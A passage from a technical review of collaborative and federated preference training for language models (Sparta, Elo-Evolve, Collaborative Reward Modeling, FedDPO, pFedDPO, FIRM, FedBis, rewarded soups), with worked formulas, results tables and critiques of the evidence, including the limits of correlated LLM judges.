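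### One iteration of Sparta

The main experiment used ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on a different set of instructions, such as programming tasks or questions about scientific papers. An iteration covers 1,000 prompts and has five steps for each:

1. The algorithm picks one model at random. With probability 0.6 it also picks the opponent at random, and otherwise it picks one of the five models closest in reputation.
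2. Both models answer the prompt.
3. The other eight models score each answer out of ten. The algorithm averages the scores, weighting each judge by its reputation.
4. The two answers form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred response.
5. The algorithm updates the reputations of the two competitors.

At the end of each iteration, all ten models train on all the pairs with DPO. Each model writes about a tenth of the answers, so about 90% of the text it learns from comes from the other nine. Jiang and colleagues ran eight iterations.

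### How reputation works

All models start with the same reputation. If model A, with reputation R_A, competes against model B, and their average scores are s_A and s_B, A's new reputation is

R_A + κ · (s_A − s_B) · tanh(σ_A) · max(|Φ(z_A) − Φ(z_B)|, ε).

Here σ_A is the standard deviation of A's recent changes in reputation (with a minimum value), so unstable reputations change faster. The tanh keeps this factor below 1. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z_A is R_A − R_B divided by √(σ_A² + σ_B²). For B, z_B = −z_A. The constant κ is 1 in the experiments, and ε is a small number that stops the update from vanishing.

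Suppose, for illustration, that A has a reputation of 100 and B has 102, both standard deviations are 1, and A wins by 7.5 to 6.5. Then z_A is −1.41, the two values of Φ are 0.079 and 0.921, and their difference is 0.843. Since tanh(1) = 0.762, A gains 1 × 0.762 × 0.843 = 0.64 and B loses the same amount. Their new reputations are 100.64 and 101.36.

Jiang and colleagues intend the last factor to give a larger reward for beating a stronger opponent. But the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so it doesn't matter which model was the favourite. If B had won by one point, it would also have gained 0.64. The formula therefore gives large updates to mismatches and small ones to close contests. A model with a lead can extend it quickly by beating weaker models. Jiang and colleagues observed that the ten models separated into stable tiers, and the formula may have contributed to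 this.

A second rule reduces the influence of weak judges. In the second iteration, the judge with the lowest reputation permanently loses its vote. In the third, the second-lowest has its weight cut to 0.1. Each later iteration moves one place up the ranking and sets a weight 0.1 higher, ending with 0.6 for the seventh-lowest in the eighth iteration. If the rule affects a different judge each time, only three still have full weight at the end.

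### Results on twelve tests

Jiang and colleagues compared Sparta with the best initial model and four methods that train a single model. In Self-Rewarding, the model scores its own answers, and in Meta-Rewarding it also assesses its own judgements. SPIN trains a model to distinguish its previous answers from reference answers. SPPO trains a policy against itself and uses an outside reward model. The first ten rows of the table show accuracy in per cent, and the last two show scores out of ten given by Gemini-1.5-Flash.

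| Test | Best initial model | Best baseline | Sparta |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 59.9 | 62.3 | 66.2 |
| NormAd (etiquette), by country | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| NormAd, by value | 68.1 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| NormAd, by rule of thumb | 70.0 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.8 | 78.5 | 81.3 |
| MATH, easy | 51.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 |
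| MATH, medium | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| MATH, hard | 19.9 | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.0 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| COM² (common sense) | 5.27 | 5.74 | 6.35 |
| Alpaca (open instructions) | 5.36 | 5.56 | 7.12 |

Sparta was best or joint best on ten of the twelve tests. Jiang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 7% over the best baseline on reasoning and instruction following, with a maximum of 28.1% on Alpaca. Across all twelve tests in the table, the average relative gain is 4.4%, or 2.2% without Alpaca. Some of the differences are tiny. Each NormAd test has 132 questions, so the lead on the "value" version amounts to two or three answers.

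The way models were selected may also have helped Sparta. For each test, Jiang and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best of 80 checkpoints (ten models over eight iterations). Training a single model for eight iterations would give only eight checkpoints to choose from.

The two largest gains were on Alpaca and COM², where another language model, Gemini, scored the answers. Jiang and colleagues note that when two answers reached the same conclusion, Sparta's judges tended to reject the shorter one. If Gemini also gives longer answers higher scores, part of these gains could come from length. The gains on GSM8K and MedQA are better evidence because those questions have known answers.

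### Pool size and diversity

Larger pools did better. The best model in a pool of ten scored 19.1% higher on Alpaca, 33.1% higher on COM² and 6.1% higher on MedQA than the best model in a pool of three. But two models compete at a time, which leaves eight judges in a pool of ten and only one in a pool of three. The gains could therefore come from more varied answers, more judges or both.

A second experiment kept the pool at ten models and varied how many were distinct. Ten different models scored 18.5% higher on average than ten copies of the best one. Both pools had the same number of judges, so differences between the policies helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether they helped more in writing answers or in judging them.

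When Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm, scores fell on all four tests. Without reputation updates, the Alpaca score fell from 7.12 to 6.17 and GSM8K from 81.3% to 76.5%, which is below the best initial model. This is surprising because the average correlation between a model's reputation and its performance was only 0.21. One possible reason is that reputation also affects which opponents are chosen and which judges lose their votes, so freezing it changes much more than the weighting of scores. Choosing every opponent by reputation, with no random matches, reduced the Alpaca score further, to 6.04.

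### Did the models become more alike?

They did, by most of the available measures. Jiang and colleagues had all ten models answer the same prompts and compared the answers in pairs. Edit distance counts changed characters, BLEU distance compares short sequences of words, and embedding distance compares meaning. Gemini also rated how varied the answers were. The last two columns show the same measures for ten answers from one self-rewarding model.

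| Measure | Sparta, first iteration | Sparta, last iteration | One model, first iteration | One model, last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| BLEU distance | 0.946 | 0.918 | 0.859 | 0.867 |
| Embedding distance | 0.178 | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.134 |
| Gemini's rating | 6.12 | 6.42 | 5.73 | 5.90 |

The most striking change was in meaning. At first, answers from different Sparta models were much further apart than repeated answers from one model. By the end, the two distances were nearly equal, at 0.142 and 0.134. Wording still differed more between models than between repeated answers from one model, and Gemini's rating rose slightly.

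These measures mix diversity between policies with diversity within each policy. The distance between answers from different models could have fallen simply because each model became more repetitive. Sampling several answers from each of the ten models would distinguish the two effects, but the comparison has only one answer from each. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the loss of diversity as a limitation and suggest that it may eventually stop the improvement.

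Theory predicts some convergence, but a limited amount. Take the earlier simplification of a policy as a table of logits. A DPO step on a pair raises the logit of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one by

η · β · σ(−m),

where η is the step size and m is β times the amount by which the policy has already widened the gap between the two, relative to its own reference. Every model starts the first iteration with m = 0 and then trains on the same pairs, so the changes are identical in every model. As with pooled answers in SAPO, the gaps in log-odds between the models therefore stay constant, though their probabilities can still converge.

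### When the judges share a mistake

One of Jiang and colleagues' own examples shows how this agreement can go wrong. A medical exam question asks which condition a healthy five-day-old boy fed only breast milk is most at risk of without supplements. Both competitors chose iron-deficiency anaemia, and the judges preferred the longer answer, which also argued against rickets. But rickets is almost certainly the right answer. A lack of vitamin D causes it, and according to *Vitamin D*, guidance from the US public health agency CDC, breast milk alone doesn't provide enough of the vitamin and supplements should begin in the first few days of life. All ten models then trained on this pair, which rewarded the more detailed defence of a wrong answer.

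Many judges are little protection if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and calculated that the ten gave only as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula reproduces this figure. For n judges whose errors have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

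n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With the same correlation, Sparta's eight judges would be equivalent to 3.2 independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this above 1/ρ, or 4.8. Sparta's judges all come from one original model and train on the same pairs, so their errors are probably more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, eight judges would be equivalent to 1.8 independent judges.

Similarity between judge and competitor adds to the problem. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, which inflates the measured accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges score similar models higher after controlling for accuracy, and that this effect is larger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters,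 a range that includes Sparta's 7-billion-parameter judges.

Using judges from different families may not be enough. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of twelve judges in several languages, the five best agreed more with one another (0.46) than with people (0.28), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and people disagreed with it, although in most of these cases people had considered the answers equally good. Two judges from the same family agreed about as much as any other two. Hossain and colleagues also found strong correlations between leading models from different companies.

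Reputation weights can't correct a mistake that most judges make, because the same judges determine the reputations. If they all score long answers higher, the model that writes the longest ones wins more often and gains more influence over later contests. Weighting helps only when the judges disagree and the more reliable ones already have higher reputations. Jiang and colleagues warn that a biased model could gain a high reputation and spread its bias through the pool.

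Their control experiments address this danger only indirectly. The comparison with Self-Rewarding suggests that a varied pool judges better than one model, and the gains on GSM8K show that shared mistakes didn't outweigh the useful feedback there. A more direct test, which Jiang and colleagues don't report, would take questions with known answers and count how often the judges preferred the right answer when only one competitor had found it. Repeating the count in every iteration would show whether the judges became less reliable as the models grew more alike.

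### One policy against a pool of opponents

Using an outside judge removes the circularity, but the judge can still make errors. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, training a single policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against three fixed Qwen models that are larger or newer. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the judge, Qwen3-14B, compares each one with the same stored answer from one opponent. Each answer gets a reward of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the policy. An answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's automatically gets 0.

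The opponent's text never enters the loss, so it affects the policy only through the verdict. The whole group of answers is judged against the same opponent. If they all win or all lose, GRPO gets no learning signal, so opponents about as strong as the policy are the most useful.

Elo-Evolve finds such opponents with the Elo system from chess. The policy's expected win rate against opponent M is

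E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_M − R_policy)/400)),

and a contest changes its rating by 32 · (result − E). The policy starts at 1350. Against an opponent rated 1700, its expected win rate is 11.8%, so a win adds 28.2 points and a loss costs 3.8. Unlike Sparta's formula, this does give a larger reward for an upset.

The algorithm chooses each opponent with a probability proportional to exp(−|R_policy − R_M|/T). At T = 200, the opponents' initial ratings of 1400, 1700 and 2000 give probabilities of about 79%, 18% and 4%. As the policy's rating rises, the algorithm chooses the stronger opponents more often.

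After 500 training steps, the results were as follows. The second AlpacaEval column corrects for the length of the answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.35 | 33.59 | 7.84 |
| Scores from a reward model | 49.01 | 37.41 | 7.79 |
| Against Qwen2.5-14B only | 48.20 | 35.84 | 7.99 |
| Against Qwen2.5-32B only | 51.18 | 35.55 | 7.89 |
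| Against Qwen3-8B only | 46.46 | 34.26 | 7.86 |
| Elo-Evolve | 51.18 | 38.03 | 7.82 |

With scores corrected for length, choosing opponents by rating gained 2.5 points over using the best single opponent and 0.6 points over using an ordinary reward model. Without the correction, it gained nothing over the single opponent. On MT-Bench, Elo-Evolve reached 8.04 at step 300 but ended slightly below the untrained model.

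The score of the policy trained only against Qwen3-8B fell from 8.15 to 7.86. Zhao and colleagues attribute this decline to Qwen3-8B becoming a weaker opponent, but Qwen3-8B didn't train, and its answers were stored in advance. The decline may instead come from chance or from the policy adapting too closely to what the judge scores highly.

The judge was not very reliable either. Zhao and colleagues tested it on pairs of creative texts that experts had rated from 1 to 5. It chose the higher-rated text 55.1% of the time when the ratings differed by one point and 56.2% when they differed by four, with a maximum of 64.4% in between. They still recommend comparisons, because the same model's individual scores were almost unrelated to the experts' ratings.

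### Two models that select each other's data

Human labels contain mistakes too. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains two reward models at the same time and uses each to filter preference pairs for the other. Most of the paper's main experiments start from human preferences in the HH-RLHF dataset. The models exchange only a selection of the existing pairs, not answers or verdicts of their own.

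Both models calculate the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss of every pair in each batch. If a model gives the preferred answer a reward 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. With the labels swapped, it would be 2.13. A high loss is therefore a sign of a wrong label or a difficult pair. Each model picks the 70% or 80% of pairs with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. The method resembles co-teaching, but adds a curriculum that presents the easiest pairs first in each pass through the data, so that the two models develop at a similar pace.

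Zhang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without randomly swapping 40% of the labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a separate collection of preference pairs.

| Training | Original labels (%) | 40% of labels swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 66.53 | 64.42 |
| One model filters its own data | 71.24 | 67.56 |
| Curriculum only | 73.72 | 71.50 |
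| Mutual filtering only | 75.06 | 72.25 |
| CRM (both) | 77.63 | 74.36 |

CRM outperformed the standard model by 9.94 points with 40% of labels swapped and by 11.1 points with the original labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain on the original labels to mistakes already in the data. Combining two separately trained reward models gave only 68.79%, so adding a second model wasn't enough by itself.

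With 40% of labels swapped, accuracy on reasoning rose from 72.5% to 86.2%, but accuracy on the difficult conversation pairs fell from 44.1% to 34.9%, a drop that the average hides. A filter that discards high-loss pairs could well cause this drop, since it also removes correct examples that are hard to learn.

The same approach works with two policies that train with DPO and filter pairs for each other. GPT-4 compared their answers with reference answers on three tasks at three levels of noise. With a tie counted as half a win, CRM's win rate averaged 76.3%, compared with 71.6% for the best rival method. The two policies did about equally well, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the distance between them. The policies must have trained on much of the same data, because two selections of 80% from one batch share at least 60% of the batch.

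Mutual filtering also needs the models to stay somewhat different. Identical models would select the same pairs, so each would in effect filter its own data, and self-filtering did much worse in the experiment. Pairing a Llama model with a Qwen model of the same size gave 78.76%, slightly more than two Llama models (77.63%) or two Qwen models (77.22%).

Shared errors are less dangerous here than in Sparta, because the two models can drop a human label but can't replace it with their own. A label can still look wrong merely because it expresses a minority's taste. If 80% of raters prefer one style and 20% another, both models will probably learn the majority's preference and give the minority's pairs a high loss. A filter that removes a fifth of each batch could then discard most of the minority's judgements, and the models would agree partly because neither had learned from them.

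## Preference training across clients that keep their data private

In Sparta and Collaborative Reward Modeling, every model has access to the same preference pairs. Hospitals or companies with confidential pairs can't share them. In federated learning, each participant, or client, keeps its data and sends a central server only updates to the model's weights.

### Federated averaging and DPO

The standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), dates from 2017. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, combined it with DPO and named the result FedDPO. Each round has four steps:

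1. The server sends the shared policy to the clients taking part in the round.
2. Each client trains its copy for a few steps on its own pairs, using the DPO loss.
3. The clients send their new weights to the server.
4. The server averages the weights, and the result becomes the shared policy for the next round.

If client k has n_k pairs and ends the round with weights θ_k, the new shared weights are Σ_k n_k θ_k / Σ_k n_k. Clients with more pairs therefore have more influence.

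All clients use the same frozen instruction-following model as their reference throughout, so their references can't diverge. This is harder to arrange without a server. *Vision Paper* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) warns that clients that exchange weights only with their neighbours may end up with different references. It suggests that each client periodically reset its reference to an average of its neighbours' policies.

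To save computation, Ye and colleagues train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to it. Each client sends 4.2 million numbers per round instead of 6.7 billion. But averaging A and B separately isn't the same as averaging their product. For example, if A and B are single numbers, both 1 on one client and both −1 on the other, each client changes W by 1, but the averaged adapter changes it by 0. The error is small if the clients' adapters have changed little since the last merge.

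The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and two sets of preference pairs. UltraFeedback has 62,000 prompts with responses scored by GPT-4, and HH-RLHF has 161,000 human comparisons. Ye and colleagues split each set at random among five clients. In each of 100 rounds, two clients trained for ten steps each. The table includes three variants of FedAvg. FedProx adds a penalty for moving away from the shared weights, SCAFFOLD corrects each client's gradient for its difference from the others', and FedAvgM adds momentum to the server's updates. The last column shows how often the model refused harmful requests from the AdvBench test.

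| Training | MT-Bench after UltraFeedback (out of 10) | MT-Bench after HH-RLHF (out of 10) | Refusals after HH-RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.05 | 15.6 |
| One client alone | 4.35 | 4.10 | 31.4 |
| FedAvg | 4.52 | 4.20 | 39.0 |
| FedProx | 4.46 | 4.12 | 19.2 |
| SCAFFOLD | 4.16 | 4.22 | 44.8 |
| FedAvgM | 4.39 | 4.22 | 42.9 |

FedAvg beat training on one client's data in every column. This is good evidence that clients gain from each other's data, but not that averaging can reconcile different preferences, because a random split gives every client a similar mix of opinions.

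Another of their experiments gave the clients different data, but it used ordinary instruction tuning instead of preference training. The four clients held general, mathematical, programming and financial examples respectively. The merged model had the best average rank across the four domains, but in three of them it did worse than the specialist client. In finance, for example, it scored 0.805 and the specialist scored 0.834.

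### How local steps separate the clients

Suppose two clients start a round with the same weights, and their gradients, g₁ and g₂, stay roughly constant. After E steps of size η, the distance between their weights is

η · E · ‖g₁ − g₂‖.

Doubling the number of local steps doubles the distance, and the next merge brings it back to zero.

With plain gradient descent and a merge after every step, federated averaging gives the same result as training on all the pairs together. If clients take several local steps between merges, the result differs because each client calculates its later gradients at different parameters from the others. Each client's policy then moves toward the optimum for its own data, a problem known as client drift.

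*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) analyses how disagreement between clients affects FedDPO, using a simplified class of policies. It measures disagreement by the gradient diversity κ², the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the mean gradient of all clients. The bound on how close training comes to a stationary point includes a term proportional to η²κ², where η is the step size. This term remains however many rounds are run, although a smaller η reduces it.

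### Two clients with opposite labels

Suppose two clients hold the same prompt with the same two answers, but one client's user prefers A and the other's prefers B. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin

m = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)),

which measures how far training has shifted the policy from B towards A. The first client's loss is −log σ(m), the second's is −log σ(−m), and their sum is

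log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m).

The sum of the two losses is lowest at m = 0, where each is 0.693. Moving to m = 2 would reduce the first client's loss to 0.127 but raise the second's to 2.127. At zero margin, the merged policy has the same odds of A against B as the reference. If the reference is 50/50, each client gets the wrong answer half the time. If the reference is 80/20, the merged policy stays at 80/20, which suits the first client only because the reference already favoured A.

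Local training moves the clients away from this compromise in every round. Take β = 0.1 and a 50/50 reference, and let each local step raise a client's margin m for its preferred response by 0.1 · σ(−m). After one step, the first client gives A a probability of 62% and the second gives it 38%. After three steps they are at 81% and 19%, and after ten at 98.9% and 1.1%. If merging averages their log-odds, the shared policy returns to 50/50 and the next round repeats the same drift. Local training never reaches a stable point, because with a single label the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

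The merged policy stays in the middle only if the clients have equal weight. If the first client has three-quarters of the weight, the combined loss is lowest at m = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At β = 1, this gives A a probability of 75%. A smaller β exaggerates the larger client's preference, as Slocum and colleagues showed for majorities in general.

Client drift can also shift the compromise. With the same 3:1 weights, β = 1 and 100 local steps per round, the merged policy settles at about 81% instead of 75%. In a round this long, the policy each client reaches depends mainly on how long it trained, and the average of these policies is not the one that minimises the average loss.

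### A private adapter for each client

One way to serve both clients is to merge only part of the policy. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, do this with a method called pFedDPO. All clients share a base model with weights θ, and each client i also has a private adapter φ_i that never leaves it. Unlike in ordinary LoRA training, the base weights aren't frozen. In each round, a client loads the latest base, adds its stored adapter and takes E steps of the form

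θ_i ← θ_i − η ∇_θ L_i(θ_i, φ_i)
φ_i ← φ_i − η ∇_φ L_i(θ_i, φ_i),

where L_i is the DPO loss on its own pairs. It then uploads only the change in the base, and the server averages these changes.

In the example with opposite labels, the clients' changes to the base cancel out, while their adapters keep the disagreement. Suppose the base and the adapter respond equally to each step, and the clients take three steps per round. The two policies then assign answer A probabilities of 81% and 19% after the first merge, and 98% and 2% after the third. Each client now gets the answer its user prefers, but the policies have drifted apart.

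Jiang and Sarkar's convergence result concerns the loss F(θ), which is the average of the clients' losses after each has found the best adapter for the base θ. If S clients take part in each of R rounds and the step size is small enough, the average squared gradient of F is at most

2(F(θ₀) − F*)/(ηER) + 8Lηζ²/S + 16L²η²E·κ_eff² + 16L²η²E²ζ²/S + Cε.

Here F* is the lowest possible loss, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and ζ² is the noise from training on small batches. κ_eff² is the gradient diversity that remains after the adapters have absorbed what they can. The last term accounts for adapters that haven't yet reached their best setting. The bound for plain FedDPO has κ² in place of κ_eff² and no last term, so private adapters improve the bound if they remove enough diversity to outweigh the extra term.

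Jiang and Sarkar show that κ_eff² is smaller than κ² only under certain conditions, chiefly that the clients' adapters change the weights in similar directions. Adapters also can't absorb disagreement in layers they don't modify, and the adapters in their experiments modify only part of the attention layers. The diversity term in the bound grows in proportion to E, whereas the squared distance between drifting clients grows with E². This difference matters little for the three local steps in their experiments but could matter for much longer rounds.

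They tested the method on human preferences with DistilGPT-2, a small model with 82 million parameters. There were five clients with 120 pairs each, and training ran for 80 rounds with β = 0.2. One dataset, SHP, infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. The results on it were as follows:

| Method | Gradient norm | Training loss | Accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner with all the data | 0.70 | 0.10 (unstable) | 75% |
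| FedDPO | 0.2 | 0.05 | 82% |
| pFedDPO | 0.02 | 0.06 | 80% |

Plain FedDPO did slightly better than private adapters on loss and accuracy. The adapters did better only on gradient norm, and a low norm means that training has nearly stopped changing the base, not that the policy is good. The single learner is a weak baseline because it used four pairs per step, while the five clients together used twenty.

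On HH-RLHF, pFedDPO again had a lower gradient norm than FedDPO and a marginally lower loss. Jiang and Sarkar report its accuracy as about 95% in one passage and 90–92% in another, compared with 92% for FedDPO, so it is unclear whether personalisation improved accuracy there.

The measured gradient diversity on SHP fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200. Jiang and Sarkar call this consistent with their theory but acknowledge that general progress in training may explain part of the fall. It could explain the whole fall, because the DPO gradient contains a factor that equals 0.5 at the start and about 0.06 for a pair with a loss of 0.06. If every pair had reached that loss, this factor alone would reduce the squared differences between gradients by almost 99%. Jiang and Sarkar didn't measure the diversity under FedDPO, which would have separated the two explanations.

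The experiment also provides little evidence about clients who disagree. Jiang and Sarkar divided the pairs among the clients at random and measured accuracy on the same pairs used for training. With so few pairs, a client could do well by memorising them. A much better test would use clients with opposed preferences and measure accuracy on new pairs. It would also include clients that train alone, to show whether the shared base helps.

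FedPDPO, a personalised form of federated DPO by Zhu and colleagues, shares the adapters and keeps each client's output layer and reward component private. Jiang and Sarkar call this the opposite trade-off to pFedDPO's. It requires much less communication than pFedDPO, which uploads changes to the entire base model in every round.

Keeping an adapter private doesn't fully protect a client's data either. An attacker could reconstruct some of the data from the base updates, and Jiang and Sarkar note that full updates may leak more than small adapter updates. Servers can defend against malicious clients by ignoring updates that differ greatly from the rest, but in *Vision Paper*, Jiang and colleagues point out that an honest client with unusual preferences may look just like an attacker. This defence could therefore make the clients agree by excluding a minority.

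### When clients balance several objectives

Clients can drift apart even if they have the same goals. *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared policy to be helpful and harmless. The clients write answers to prompts from HH-RLHF, two reward models score the answers, and the clients update their policies with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

At each step, a client calculates a gradient for each objective, g₁ and g₂. It then chooses two non-negative weights that add up to one, λ₁ and λ₂, to minimise

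‖λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂‖² + (β/2)(λ₁² + λ₂²).

The first term favours a direction that improves both objectives, and the second discourages uneven values of λ₁ and λ₂. This β is unrelated to the temperature in DPO. The client moves in the direction λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂, and the server averages the clients' model weights as usual.

Without the second term, the choice can be very sensitive to noise. If the solution lies between 0 and 1, it is

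λ₁ = (‖g₂‖² − g₁·g₂ + β/2) / (‖g₁ − g₂‖² + β).

Suppose g₁·g₂ is 0.99 at two clients. At the first client, ‖g₁‖² is 1.01 and ‖g₂‖² is 0.99, and at the second these values are swapped. At β = 0, the first client gives the first objective 0% of the weight and the second gives it 100%. At β = 0.05, these weights become 36% and 64%.

Nourzad and colleagues found the same pattern with two clients training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. At β = 0, the clients' weights fluctuated erratically and moved apart. Harmlessness stayed low, and the helpfulness reward levelled off at about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. At β = 0.05, the weights were steadier and more alike, and the rewards were higher.

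They also prove a bound on the error from this disagreement for a simpler algorithm than PPO. With M objectives, K local steps and B prompts in each batch, it is proportional to

ηK√(M³) / (β√B).

Doubling the number of local steps doubles the bound, and doubling β halves it. The bound applies even when all clients have the same data, because the effect it bounds comes from random variation between batches. Ordinary client drift is a separate term, proportional to η²K². A very large β would make every client weight the objectives equally, whether or not they conflict, so some of the stability comes from giving up flexibility.

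Different weights don't necessarily produce very different policies. In the numerical example, the two objectives' gradients are nearly the same, so the combined update changes little even if a client switches from one to the other. Nourzad and colleagues compare the weights and the rewards, but not the distance between the clients' policies. The higher rewards suggest that regularisation improved training, but it's unclear how much closer it kept the policies.

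In the main comparison, with eight clients and β = 0.01, FIRM matched or beat a method in which the server chooses one set of weights for all clients. Giving half the clients a different reward model for helpfulness didn't change the weights or rewards much. This was a fairly mild disagreement, since both reward models were meant to measure helpfulness.

### Sharing judgements instead of policies

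A different approach is to learn the clients' preferences first and train only one policy, so the clients have no policies of their own that could drift apart. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called FedBis. Each client trains a selector, a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and chooses the better one. The server merges these selectors by federated averaging. It then generates pairs of answers to its own prompts, labels them with the merged selector, and trains the policy on them with DPO.

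An extension, FedBiscuit, trains three or five selectors and sends each client the one that best predicts its preferences. The server regroups the clients from time to time and keeps the groups equal in size. It labels each new pair by taking a vote among the selectors.

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on human preferences, with 53 clients for summaries and 200 for answers to questions. Language models compared the policies' summaries with human ones and their answers with GPT-4's. The table shows the win rates in per cent for two policies, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, with selectors based on Gemma-2B.

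| Training | Summaries, Gemma | Summaries, LLaMA | Answers, Gemma | Answers, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 67.3 | 76.8 | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| FedDPO | 49.0 | 77.0 | 3.28 | 4.98 |
| FedBis | 77.3 | 86.2 | 4.58 | 5.25 |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 83.8 | 91.3 | 4.03 | 5.63 |

Both methods clearly beat FedDPO on summaries. The differences on questions are small, and several are close to the margins of error of about 0.3 points. The evidence for grouping clients is mixed. FedBiscuit beat FedBis on summaries with the Gemma selectors shown here, but lost with both other selector models that Wu and colleagues tried.

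The new methods' advantage over FedDPO may come mostly from their training data rather than from how the clients shared their preferences. The new methods trained on responses from a version of the policy itself, while FedDPO trained on responses that other people or models had written. Wu and colleagues suggest that this difference probably explains FedDPO's poor result. A fairer comparison would train FedDPO on the policy's own responses, labelled by the clients.

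Selectors also don't resolve real conflicts between clients. If two equally large clients label a pair in opposite ways, the merged selector should be close to undecided, but the server still labels whichever answer scores slightly higher as preferred. Voting can exclude a minority entirely. If 20% of clients prefer a different style and the server forms three equal groups, the minority can dominate at most one group. It therefore loses every vote on style, and the policy trains on labels that all favour the majority.

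### What each method lets differ

Merging often, penalising movement and keeping adapters private are three ways of controlling the differences between clients' policies. The table shows the probability of A under each client's policy when these methods are applied to the two clients with opposite labels, again at β = 0.1. The FedProx figures are based on the assumption that each step also pulls the margin back by 0.4 times its distance from the shared value.

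| Method | Just before the first merge | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge after every step | 62% and 38% | 50% and 50% |
| Merge after ten steps | 98.9% and 1.1% | 50% and 50% |
| Merge after ten steps, with FedProx | 76% and 24% | 50% and 50% |
| Merge after ten steps, with private adapters | 99.97% and 0.03% | 98.3% and 1.7% |

Frequent merging keeps the policies close throughout training but requires more communication. It suits clients who want the same policy and differ only in which examples they have. Averaging only once, after training, is the opposite extreme and amounts to a single very long round.

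FedProx allows longer rounds because its penalty limits how far each client can drift. In the example, the clients would stay at about 76% and 24% even after a thousand local steps. The penalty also limits useful changes, which may explain the low refusal rate in Ye and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that it slowed the learning of both helpfulness and harmlessness. FedProx penalises distance between weights, so a small change in weights incurs little penalty even if it greatly alters behaviour.

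Only private adapters leave the clients' policies different after the merge. They suit clients with lasting disagreements, but the shared base doesn't limit how far the complete policies can diverge. In pFedDPO, only the frozen reference limits this divergence, and it does so weakly when each pair has a single label. A compromise would be to keep the adapters private and apply a FedProx-style penalty to them. With the same penalty strength and a merge after every step, the two policies in the example would settle at 76% and 24%, so each client would usually get its preferred answer without the policies moving to opposite extremes.

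## Averaging the weights of separately trained policies

Federated averaging merges policies repeatedly during training. A trainer can instead train each policy separately and average the weights once at the end. This works only if the policies start from the same model and don't move too far apart, which is a practical reason to limit drift even when it's acceptable for the policies to behave differently.

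### Why close models can be averaged

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks need not produce a good one. But smooth functions are nearly linear over short distances. If two policies have moved only a little from a common start, the model with their average weights produces roughly the average of their logits. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and renormalising, so the merged model approximates this mean of the two policies at each token.

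The error from averaging two copies' weights grows with the square of the distance between them. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab. One copy has weights (1, 1) and multiplies by 1, and the other has weights (1.1, 0.9) and multiplies by 0.99, so their average output is 0.995 times the input. The averaged weights, (1.05, 0.95), multiply by 0.9975, which is an error of 0.0025. If the second copy moves twice as far from the first, to (1.2, 0.8), the error is 0.01, four times as large. A copy at (−1, −1) computes the same function as the first, but their weights cancel when averaged, like the adapters in federated averaging.

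Large networks have a huge number of such equivalent arrangements, because swapping hidden units also leaves the output unchanged. Two networks trained from scratch usually end up with different arrangements. Copies of one pre-trained model start with the same arrangement, and fine-tuning seldom moves them far enough to lose it.

### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, applied this to policies with different rewards. The method trains one policy per reward, all from the same model, and then forms the weights λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, where the λs are non-negative and add up to one. It relies on a property called linear mode connectivity, which they define for every reward R_k as

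R_k(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + λ₂R_k(θ₂) + ….

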